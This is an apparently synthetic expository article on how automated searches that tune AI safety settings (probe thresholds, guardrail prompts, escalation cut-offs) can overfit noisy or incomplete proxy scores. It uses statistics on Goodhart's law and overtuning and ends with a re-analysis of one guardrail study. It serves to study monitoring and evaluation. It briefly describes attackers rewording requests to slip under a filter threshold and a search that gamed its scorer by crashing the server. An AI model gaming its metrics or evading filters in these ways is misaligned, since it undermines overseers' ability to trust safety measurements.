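# Proxy objectives for safety in automated parameter search

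## What is being tuned, and what number stands in for safety?

Many AI systems operate under adjustable safety settings. A chatbot has filters that block dangerous requests, a warehouse robot keeps a set distance from people, and a company that monitors its AI agents decides how suspicious an action must look before a person reviews it. Engineers often choose these settings by hand, but increasingly they use a program that tries many settings, scores each on a test and keeps the best. The score is a proxy objective, a measurement that the program optimises in place of safety. This kind of tuning goes wrong when the search finds settings that improve the score but not safety.

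A filter threshold is the simplest case. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Each filter is a probe, a small classifier that converts the internal activations of the chatbot's language model into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system intervenes before the chatbot answers. A lower τ catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless users.

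An optimiser picks τ. For each candidate value it receives a single number, a weighted average of two error rates on a validation set of short prompts:

$$L(\tau) = \frac{5 \times \text{missed-attack rate} + 50 \times \text{false-alarm rate}}{55}$$

The missed-attack rate is the share of malicious prompts that the filter lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks, or one minus the benign pass rate. With these weights, one extra percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The team justifies this weighting on the grounds that real attacks are rare.

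The formula leaves out long prompts. In the final tests, one design (the "attention probe") missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of attacks that the testers had buried in long prompts full of code. The team's preferred design missed 8.58% and 3.03%. With the two weights above applied to the short-prompt test errors, the attention probe scores 1.18% and the preferred probe 1.42%, because the attention probe raises slightly fewer false alarms (0.3% against 0.7%). Lower is better, so the attention probe scores better despite missing most of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues had left long prompts out of training because they raised its cost 22-fold, but they kept some for the final test, which revealed the gap.

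### Settings and searches

The probe is a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicit rules. A configuration is one complete choice of the adjustable settings in or around such components. A parameter search automatically tries configurations and keeps the one with the best score. The Gemini filter's configuration was a single number, but configurations usually have more parts.

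Even when only thresholds are tuned, they can be chosen by different rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set the thresholds of the classifiers that decide on refusals so that 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot traffic, would be refused. They did not weigh different errors against each other, and they measured how well the system resisted attacks only after setting the thresholds. When they put a screening classifier that used less compute in front, they chose its threshold so that it would flag the vast majority of examples from the company's internal attack tests.

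Prompts can be tuned like other settings. A guardrail is any prompt, filter or classifier that developers place around a model to block harmful inputs or outputs. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) treated the whole guardrail as one configuration. He combined four written safety instructions, each switched on or off, with three filter modes, which gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 possibilities. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternative wordings of the instructions given to a monitoring model and saw no significant improvement.

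Escalation thresholds decide which cases get a second look. A classifier that uses little compute passes everything below a lower cut-off, flags everything above an upper one, and sends the cases in between to a slower, more accurate second stage. In both the Google and the Anthropic systems, the second stage is another model, and Anthropic's first stage sends it about 10% of traffic. The same arithmetic applies when the second stage is a human reviewer, except that it uses working hours instead of compute. A tuner set to reduce those hours can do so by narrowing the range between the cut-offs.

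Robots and vehicles have adjustable safety margins. A learned controller steers, and a conventional layer takes over when the machine comes within a set distance of an obstacle. Increasing that distance usually makes the machine slower. Finally, engineers can tune training options such as learning rates, the mix of training data and the random starting point. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, which is a parameter search, though few engineers would call it one.

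The procedures that do the searching differ mainly in how they choose the next configuration to try:

- Grid search tries every combination of a list of values. It runs thin fast: with 60 trials and six settings, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) points out, a grid covers only about two values of each setting.
- Random search draws every setting at random. The same 60 trials then cover 60 different values of each setting, which helps when only one or two of the settings matter.
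- Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next trial, balancing promising regions against unexplored ones. It typically needs far fewer trials than grid or random search, according to the survey by Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, but it has to run them largely one after another.
- Evolutionary search produces new candidates from the best earlier ones. A common variant, CMA-ES, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and reshapes it around the successes. In the experiments of *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) it could reach unconventional configurations that a language model would not have proposed.
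- In search by AI agents, a language model reads the record of past trials and proposes the next one, or rewrites the code directly.

Agents are not necessarily better optimisers than classical methods. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours each to tune 14 training settings of a small language model, scoring the result in bits per byte (lower is better). TPE, a Bayesian method, reached 0.9768, random search 0.9873, and an agent confined to the 14 settings 0.9904. An agent that could also edit the training code reached 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since. For safety tuning, the ranking matters less than the freedom to edit, because designers cannot list in advance every configuration such an agent might try, as they can with Abdulkadir's 48.

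Search pressure, or how strongly a search selects on the proxy, also matters. Its simplest measure is the number of configurations tried. Abdulkadir's grid had 48 configurations. Kramár and colleagues searched for better probes using AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model rewrites programs, which generated and scored about 2,500 designs.

### The score and the goal

Write $M(c)$ for the measured score of a configuration $c$, with higher values better, and $S(c)$ for how well $c$ serves the intended safety goal: what the designers want, such as few serious harms in real use, whether or not anyone can measure it. A search that tries $c_1, \dots, c_n$ returns

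$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in \{c_1,\dots,c_n\}} M(c)$$

while the designers care about $S(\hat{c})$. For the Gemini threshold, $M$ is simply $-L$.

That formula does not include $S$. Let $c_0$ be the configuration in use before the search, and suppose the search includes it among its trials. Then $M(\hat{c}) \geq M(c_0)$, whatever the score measures, but $S(\hat{c})$ may be higher than, equal to, or lower than $S(c_0)$. If it is lower, the tuning has made the system less safe even though the log records an improvement.

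In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) draws the same distinction between a true quality $q$, which he calls uncomputable in practice, and an evaluator $e$ that the system maximises. He calls the difference the proxy-quality gap.

During the search, teams often estimate $M$, itself a stand-in for safety, with a smaller test. If the configuration includes training options, each value of $M$ requires a complete training run, and even a prompt change requires a new round of test conversations. Abdulkadir scored each trial of his automated search on 10 prompts per dataset and re-tested only the five best configurations on 50. Small tests have random error, so a search that keeps the highest of many scores selects partly for luck.

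### Why safety itself is rarely the score

The obvious remedy would be to measure $S$ and optimise that. Three things stand in the way, and rarity is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a configuration fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves this chance at 5% solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

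For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Under this "rule of three", zero failures in $n$ trials gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. If a system passes all 50 prompts in a test, its failure rate could still be nearly 6%, and if the test has only 10 prompts, the rate could be 26%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials with no failures, or about 474,000 with one failure.

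Testing one configuration this way takes 300,000 clean trials, so testing all 48 of Abdulkadir's would take 14.4 million. A team can and should reserve this test for the winning configuration, but it must then pick the winner using a less demanding measure.

In Anthropic's attack tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk failures in 695,000 queries that hired attackers sent to an older system, and 2 in 226,000 sent to a newer one. The rate per query fell by about half. But if the two systems were equally weak and each query were an independent trial, a result at least this favourable to the newer system would occur about one time in four. Repeated queries from the same attacker are not independent, so the evidence of improvement is even weaker. The rate is also a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because the attackers were trying to break in.

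Some failures can't be tested by letting them happen. An engineer cannot tune a car's braking margin by counting injured pedestrians. Similarly, Anthropic's testers had language models grade each chatbot answer against a rubric instead of testing whether someone could build a weapon from it. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. The 13 and the 2 are counts of these rubric scores.

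Other concepts have no agreed measure. Even whether a model refused can be unclear. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, two people independently labelled 200 responses as refusal or compliance and agreed on 90.5%. A standard keyword method, which looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", missed 41 of the 94 responses that the annotators eventually agreed were refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. A prompt search that used the keyword count as its score would favour prompts that make models refuse in the expected words.

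The benign pass rate can depend even more on the choice of test questions than on the choice of label. Anthropic's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a harder science set. The benign pass rate was therefore 98.5% on MMLU and about 74% on GPQA.

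Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no developer can in practice turn an intention such as "satisfy human preferences" into an exact formal objective, so some misspecification is inevitable. That seems right for general-purpose chatbots. It is less convincing for a robot that must not hit anyone, because the goal is easy enough to state and the difficulty is measuring rare collisions.

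### Goodhart's law

The danger is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once someone uses it to control the outcome. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In its model, a "regulator" wants a high value of a goal but can observe only a metric, and accepts only states of the world whose metric exceeds a cut-off. In tuning, the states are configurations, the goal is $S$, and keeping only the top scorer is the strictest possible cut-off.

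An imperfect metric is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If $M = S + \text{error}$, selecting for high $M$ also selects for high error, so the winner's safety tends to fall short of its score. For instance, a search that compares 200 thresholds on 50 test attacks tends to return one that happens to work well on those 50. The distribution of the error determines whether the top scorers are only less safe than their scores suggest or also less safe than the candidates just below them.

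In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the metric and the goal are no longer related as they were before. Suppose engineers found that, among the following distances they tried on a self-driving car, longer gaps went with both less hard braking and fewer crashes. A search that minimises hard braking may settle on a gap so long that other drivers keep cutting in. A statistician can correct for a regressional error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the relationship can change suddenly as optimisation gets stronger.

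Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's actions on the world break the link between metric and goal. In the simplest case, the regulator changes the metric's value directly. Kramár and colleagues saw this when they used AlphaEvolve to improve attack prompts for testing. Their scoring code counted a missing reply as a successful attack, and the search sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server. The team changed the metric to count a missing reply as a failure.

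Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, attackers who work out a filter's threshold can reword their requests until they score just below it, which makes a threshold tuned on earlier attacks much less useful.

A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the "adversarial" one of these categories is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional variant is not what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, but it matters little to someone tuning a filter, because the chosen configuration performs worse than its score suggests either way, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together.

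The attention probe is hard to classify. Safety depends on both short and long prompts, but the validation score covered only short ones. The failure was systematic because the probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a brief malicious passage is diluted when a lot of harmless code surrounds it. Short prompts contain little to dilute the passage, so testing more of them would not have exposed the problem. If performance on long prompts had instead varied independently of the validation score, the missing part would have acted like noise, which is the regressional case.

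## How much can a search fool itself when the metric is only noisy?

Suppose a team has fixed every gap in its test, so that each configuration's score is right on average and only random error remains. The configuration with the best score will still tend to be less safe than its score suggests, which is the regressional case of Goodhart's law. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this shortfall and showed that it can be substantial.

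The smallest example has three options, all with a true value of zero, and estimates whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment shrinks when the true values differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper stated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after finding an error in their simulation. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (originally reported as 0.22), and at three standard deviations it is 0.07.

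### Working back from the score to the truth

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let the true safety $S$ of the candidate configurations vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$, and let the test add an independent error with standard deviation $e$:

$$S \sim N(\mu, s^2), \qquad M = S + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, e^2)$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $S$ given the score $M$ is proportional to

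$$\exp\left(-\frac{(S-\mu)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{(M-S)^2}{2e^2}\right)$$

Collecting the terms in $S$ gives another normal distribution, with mean

$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid M] = \mu + h^2 (M - \mu), \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

The factor $h^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between configurations. If $h^2$ is one half, a configuration that scores 10 points above average probably has a true value about 5 points above average. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. It applies to the winner as much as to any other configuration, because the search picks the winner using only the scores.

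The best of $n$ scores lies on average $\kappa_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score is therefore too high by

$$\mathbb{E}[M(\hat{c}) - S(\hat{c})] = (1 - h^2)\,\kappa_n\sqrt{s^2 + e^2} = \frac{\kappa_n e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

If the configurations don't differ at all ($s = 0$), this is $\kappa_n e$, and the winner's whole lead is luck.

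The test size matters more than the number of configurations. Four times as many prompts halve $e$, while $\kappa_n$ grows slowly, from 0.85 for 3 configurations to 2.2 for 48 and about 3.5 for 2,500, roughly the number of designs in the AlphaEvolve search for Gemini probes.

### A worked example

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks after which the output is labelled harmful, so here lower is better and the signs reverse. Borrowing sample sizes from Abdulkadir's guardrail study, take 48 configurations that all have a true attack success rate of 0.45, and test each on 50 prompts. The standard error of one measured rate is

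$$e = \sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{50}} \approx 0.070$$

If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 48 rates averages about $0.45 - 2.23 \times 0.070 \approx 0.29$. The team would record a fall from 45% to 29% even though all 48 configurations are equally safe. With 24 configurations and 10 prompts each, $e$ is 0.157, $\kappa_{24}$ is 1.95, and the lowest rate averages about 0.14. These figures use a normal approximation; the exact binomial values are 0.30 and 0.16.

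Real configurations do differ. The lower half of this table assumes that their true rates vary around 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Configurations | Prompts each | True rates | Winner's measured rate | Winner's expected true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 50 | all 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 10 | all 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 48 | 50 | vary around 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 10 | vary around 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

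In the third row, the search usefully cuts the true rate from 0.45 to 0.27, though the reported rate is 0.18. With 10 prompts, the true reduction is much smaller, while the reported reduction is much larger.

Teams usually test every configuration on the same prompts, which reduces the effect. If the 50 prompts happen to be easy to defend against, all 48 configurations benefit, so none gains an advantage. The remaining effect depends on how often two configurations get different results on the same prompt. If their results were independent, they would differ on about half the prompts. If they differ on only 20%, the part of the error that varies between configurations has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.10/50} \approx 0.045$, and the winner appears to score 0.35 instead of 0.29.

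Language models that tune their own prompts show errors of a similar size. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as school mathematics and sorting questions by topic. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best if it beat the current one on a fixed set of test items. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items the loop never used. In a preregistered study, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the loop selected on 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it selected on 256.

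### When noise alone makes a system worse

In the cases so far, the winning configuration's score overstates how good it is, but it is still the best choice given the scores. If all configurations come from the same pool and are tested the same way, shrinkage pulls every score towards the same mean and leaves the order unchanged.

However, the configuration already in use often does not come from the same pool. Engineers may have refined it for months, so that most changes make it worse. Hu and Tang found that after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites improved on the version they would replace, depending on the model and task.

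Let the true gain of a change average $\mu$, now a negative number, with spread $s$, and let $e$ be the error in the measured gain. By the shrinkage formula, the expected true gain is positive only if the measured gain exceeds

$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

Suppose the average change makes a guardrail 5 points worse, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The test has 50 prompts, and the old and new versions get different results on 20% of them, so the noise variance is $e^2 = 0.20/50 = 0.004$. The threshold is then $\tau = 0.05 \times 0.004 / 0.0025 = 0.08$. A new version must beat the old one by more than 8 points before the team should expect any improvement, but a search that keeps any version with a higher score will accept a gain of 2 points.

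Accepting changes based on noisy scores can degrade a system over many rounds. In the extreme case where every proposed change makes the guardrail exactly 2 points worse, a single proposal tested on 50 fresh prompts still looks like an improvement about 38% of the time. After 20 rounds, the team has on average accepted seven or eight changes, each logged as a gain, and the guardrail is about 15 points worse. Hu and Tang derive the general form of this result and class it as regressional Goodhart.

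The decline may be rarer in practice than the arithmetic implies. Most loops reuse the same test items, so a version that won by luck keeps its high score, and later proposals have to beat that score. This may block good changes as well as bad ones. A steady decline appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones.

### How often tuning overshoots

The broadest measurements come from ordinary machine learning, where engineers tune training options against a validation error. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, separate two things that noise does. Write $\hat{E}$ for the validation error, $E$ for the true error, and $c^*_t$ for the configuration with the lowest validation error after $t$ trials, the leader at that point. Then

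$$\text{meta-overfitting}_t = E(c^*_t) - \hat{E}(c^*_t)$$

$$\text{overtuning}_t = E(c^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} E(c^*_{t'})$$

Meta-overfitting is the gap between the leader's true error and its measured one. Overtuning compares the current leader with the truly best of all the leaders so far, and it is positive when the search has replaced a better configuration with a worse one. To compare across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest true improvement that any leader achieved over the first configuration:

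$$\text{relative overtuning}_t = \frac{\text{overtuning}_t}{E(c^*_1) - \min_{t' \le t} E(c^*_{t'})}$$

Suppose a search has three successive leaders, whose measured missed-attack rates are 30%, 24% and 18% and whose true rates are 32%, 22% and 27%. For the final leader, meta-overfitting is 9 points and overtuning is 5 points. Relative overtuning is 5/10, so the search has lost half of the 10-point improvement it had found. If the last true rate had been 34%, relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the team would have done better to keep its first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call any value above 1 severe.

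The distinction is useful because a search can still choose well when measured error is far from true error. If every leading configuration's score is too good by the same 9 points, the search still picks the right one. A search that doesn't overtune isn't necessarily good, since one that tries only a single configuration can't overtune.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, mostly for prediction from tabular data, with some image and language tasks. The runs range from about 29 configurations to 62,208. All the runs in this part of the analysis used random search or a fixed grid. About 60% showed no overtuning, 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10% had severe overtuning.

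These percentages leave out about 38.5% of runs. Relative overtuning becomes unstable when the improvement in its denominator is close to zero, so the researchers counted only runs in which tuning improved true performance by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The severe cases make up about 6% of all runs, plus an unknown number among those excluded. Some of the excluded runs may have been harmful, because a search that never finds a real improvement can still replace its first configuration with a worse one.

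Overtuning also varies widely between collections. One, which tuned small neural networks on four regression datasets, had almost none. In two others, more than half of the runs overtuned, and more than 15% did so severely. A team therefore can't tell much from the headline figures about what to expect from its own filter.

One of those two collections had varied the conditions systematically, with 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to it to see what makes overtuning more likely, and what makes it larger when it occurs. Converted from their coefficients into odds and percentages, the main effects were:

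- **Dataset size.** With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds of any overtuning fell by almost half, and the relative amount fell by about a third.
- **Resampling**, the way a team divides its data between training and validation. The simplest method, a holdout, sets aside one fixed part for validation. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts, validates on each in turn and averages the results. Repeating that five times with different splits cut both the odds and the amount by almost 40% compared with a single holdout.
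- **Metric.** The odds were about twice as high when the search optimised ROC AUC, which scores how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, as when it optimised plain accuracy. Log loss, which grades the model's stated probabilities, raised the odds by about a quarter, but when overtuning did occur its amount was less than half of that under accuracy.
- **Learning method.** The odds for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, were five times those for a simple linear model.
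- **Length of search.** Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off towards the end of the 500 trials.

The researchers compared optimisers on runs of 250 trials scored by ROC AUC. Two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, had 9% and 21% higher odds of overtuning than random search, but when they did overtune, it was by about a quarter less. HEBO's final choices also came slightly closer to the best configuration tried. So a more capable optimiser is not necessarily more dangerous when noise is the only problem. The statistical model that a Bayesian method fits to the scores may average out some of the noise.

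Schneider and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and warn that with so much data, even negligible effects look statistically significant. None of the datasets measures the safety of a guardrail or a robot, although an attack success rate resembles accuracy in that both count each case as either right or wrong.

### Why Kaggle competitors mostly escaped

There is good evidence that people can reuse a test set thousands of times with little harm. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, where contestants submit predictions and see their score on a public part of the test set. Scores on a private part, revealed only after the competition closes, decide the winner. Entries fitted to the public part should have scored clearly worse on the private part, but in most competitions the two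 scores agreed closely. The most popular competition scored by accuracy received about 35,000 submissions. Even among the top tenth of entries in the largest competitions, any gap between the two scores was around one percentage point.

The formula for the winner's luck predicts this. One of these competitions had about 60,000 public test examples, 25,000 submissions and accuracies around 55%. The standard error of a score was therefore 0.2 percentage points, so the luckiest of 25,000 equally good, independent entries would score only about 0.8 points above its true accuracy.

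The exceptions had small or badly divided test sets. One competition had 90 public test examples, and another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, but say a reliable recommendation would need broader study.

Most safety tests are closer to the exceptions, because serious failures are so rare that even a large test produces few. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ trials, the standard error relative to $p$ itself is

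$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

and $np$ is the expected number of failures. With 10,000 prompts and a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a team expects 10 failures, and the relative error is about 32%. If 48 equally safe configurations each took such a test independently, the best would show on average fewer than 4 failures. The team would conclude that tuning had cut failures by more than 60%, with a test of the size that Roelofs and colleagues recommend.

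At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 18 of the 48 configurations would show no failures, so the score could not rank them. A thousand attack prompts generated from ten templates may also contain little more information than ten attacks, a problem similar to that of the competition with seven subjects.

### Remedies for noise

The most dependable remedy is a larger test. For the 48 configurations with a true attack success rate of 0.45, about 500 prompts each would keep the winner's average overstatement to 5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 12,300 prompts each, or almost 600,000 test conversations. Teams can run fewer conversations by stopping the test early for configurations that are clearly losing. A larger test always makes the reported score more accurate, but it doesn't always lead to a better choice. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered study, true gains grew with the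 number of selection items on the topic-sorting task but not on the mathematics task.

Cross-validation is less useful for prompts than the results above might suggest, because it averages over models trained on different parts of the data, and trying a new prompt involves no training. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that if the model's replies are deterministic, a prompt produces the same answers however the items are divided. For prompts and fixed filters, the way to reduce noise is to collect more test cases.

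Another option, which requires no extra computation, is to draw a new split between training and validation data for each configuration instead of reusing one. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) shows that this often improves the final model, most clearly when the search relies on a single holdout. Schneider and colleagues confirmed this for a holdout scored by ROC AUC, where reshuffling cut both the odds and the amount of overtuning by about a quarter. Averaged over all conditions, however, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common.

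Even where reshuffling helped, it widened the gap between the winner's validation score and its true performance by about 5 points. This fits the earlier calculation, in which sharing the same prompts reduced the winner's apparent lead, because reshuffling gives each configuration's score its own random error. It probably helps because one odd split can no longer favour a whole family of similar configurations. Hu and Tang tried a comparable method in one setting, drawing new selection items in every round, and saw no improvement in the final result.

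Smith and Winkler proposed selecting by the posterior mean, which is the shrunken estimate, instead of the raw score. This can change the choice when some configurations were tested more than others. Suppose configuration A has an attack success rate of 0.20 on 10 prompts and B has 0.26 on 50, and true rates have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Then $h^2$ is 0.29 for A and 0.67 for B, and the shrunken estimates are 0.38 and 0.32, so B is the better choice even though its raw score is worse.

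There is better evidence that this remedy corrects the reported advantage of a winner than that it helps choose the winner. When Hu and Tang selected on 16 items, the winners' average measured advantage was off by 5.0 points, and shrinkage brought it within 0.6 points of the true average. However, the estimate of $h^2$ for any single run was imprecise. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and on real data from Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

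Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 thesis by Julien-Charles Lévesque, who tuned one type of classifier on 118 datasets and got better results when he selected configurations by the posterior mean of a Bayesian optimiser's model. The model uses the scores of similar configurations as well as a configuration's own score, so it can rank a configuration lower when its high score was an isolated piece of luck. In Hu and Tang's loops, by contrast, an acceptance rule based on the shrinkage formula did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher.

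Stopping a search early can reduce overtuning, but it doesn't reliably give a better final configuration. Schneider and colleagues tested a rule that ends a Bayesian search once the largest plausible further improvement is smaller than the noise in the score of the best configuration so far. This cut the odds of overtuning by about 40%. But the final configuration was worse than the full search's nearly as often as it was better, because the rule sometimes stopped the search before it had found a good one.

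None of these methods replaces a final test, on cases that played no part in the search, to report how safe the chosen configuration is. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of an instruction on 64 unused items, which removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The final test also must not be used to choose the configuration. If a team re-tests its five best configurations on 50 fresh prompts each and reports the best result, it has run another small search. If all five had a true rate of 0.45 and their errors were independent, the reported result would be about 0.37.

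Teams can tune on their final test without noticing. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) describes how practitioners try different ways of preparing their data by hand, often without realising that this is tuning too. An engineer who rewrites a safety prompt after looking at the final results has added a configuration to the search, so the test is no longer fresh. A guarantee that covers several finalists at once also requires a correction for multiple testing. Even a fresh test only corrects for lucky scores in the search. If its prompts come from the same source as the old ones, it will miss the same kinds of attack.

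## What goes wrong when the metric leaves out part of safety?

A larger test reduces noise, but it can't reveal a harm the score leaves out. Abdulkadir's guardrail study is useful for seeing how much a score can miss, because he published detailed results for his grid and described how he computed them.

He added guardrails to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, without changing the model itself. Two of his four written instructions tell the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. The other two tell it not to write malware. For each answer, a filter uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the prompt and answer together are harmful. If it reaches a threshold, the user receives a canned refusal instead of the answer. The filter can be off, "mild" (threshold 0.5) or "strict" (threshold 0.8).

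Each of the 48 configurations faced 50 requests for malicious code, 50 well-known jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests. For the automated search, Abdulkadir combined four measurements into one score, with lower values better:

$$\text{score} = 0.4\,A_{\text{mal}} + 0.4\,A_{\text{jb}} + 0.1\,H_{\text{ben}} + 0.1\,T$$

$A_{\text{mal}}$ and $A_{\text{jb}}$ are the attack success rates for malware and jailbreak prompts. $H_{\text{ben}}$, the "benign harmful-response rate", is the share of harmless requests whose responses the classifier labels harmful. $T$ is the average response time. All four terms are normalised.

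Optuna, an open-source optimiser, ran the search in 24 trials. Abdulkadir concludes that it found configurations about as good as the best in the grid, with roughly a tenth of the evaluations and an eighth of the time. The tenth counts only the search, which took 720 test conversations against 7,200 for the grid. Re-testing the five finalists took another 750, so the total is closer to a fifth of the grid's.

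With no guardrails, the malware rate was 0.48, the jailbreak rate 0.98 and the benign harmful-response rate 0.42. The next table shows the grid results averaged over the 16 combinations of written instructions (15 for the strict filter).

| Filter | Malware attack success | Jailbreak attack success | Benign harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Strict (0.8) | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
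| Mild (0.5) | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The filter names are misleading, because the "strict" filter blocks an answer only when the classifier is at least 80% confident, and so blocks less than the "mild" one. The paper highlights a fall in the malware rate from 0.48 with the bare model to 0.38 with the strict filter, compared with 0.44 with the mild filter. Given the same answers, the mild filter would block everything the strict one does. The model generated new answers for each configuration, and the two filters' results differ by only three prompts out of 50, so the strict filter's advantage is probably noise. The averages suggest that the strict filter lowered the malware rate by only two or three points, but this reading and the noise explanation are both inferences.

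### Do blocked attacks count as successes?

The jailbreak rate stays near 0.90 even with the filter on. Abdulkadir takes this as a sign that reminders in the prompt and a general-purpose classifier aren't enough to stop jailbreaks. Another possible explanation, inferred here from his method and results, is that the score counts attacks that the filter blocked. He doesn't discuss this possibility.

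The same classifier filters and scores the answers. The paper doesn't give the threshold for scoring, but suppose it is 0.5, like the mild filter's. With that filter on, a canned refusal has already replaced every answer that the scorer would flag. If the scorer scored refusals as safe, the attack success rate would be zero. In the grid it is 0.90 for 14 of the 16 combinations of instructions and 0.88 for the other two.

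The classifier's input includes the prompt as well as the response, so the alarming text in a jailbreak prompt could make an exchange look harmful even when the response is "I can't help with that." If so, about 45 of the 50 prompts trigger the classifier however the system answers. This would explain why the written instructions hardly change the rate, since the canned refusal is the same in every configuration. It would also mean that the strict filter should never produce a lower jailbreak rate than the mild one, because it leaves in place the answers that score between 0.5 and 0.8. The strict filter's rate was equal or higher in at least 15 of the 16 combinations.

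Other explanations fit less well. If the scorer had looked at the answers before filtering, the mild filter would not have changed the measured rates, yet the benign harmful-response rate fell by almost half. A scoring threshold far below 0.5 could also leave a high rate with the filter on, but then about 45 of the 50 answers would have to score just under the filter's threshold in nearly every configuration. Pairing each jailbreak prompt with the canned refusal and running the classifier on the 50 pairs would easily settle the question.

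Another judge, a model that labels outputs as safe or unsafe, has made this kind of error. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for audio-language models, human annotators checked 500 of the judge's labels and found 43 false alarms and 3 missed harms. The topic was enough to trigger the false alarms, even though in all 43 cases the audio-language model had clearly refused and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate.

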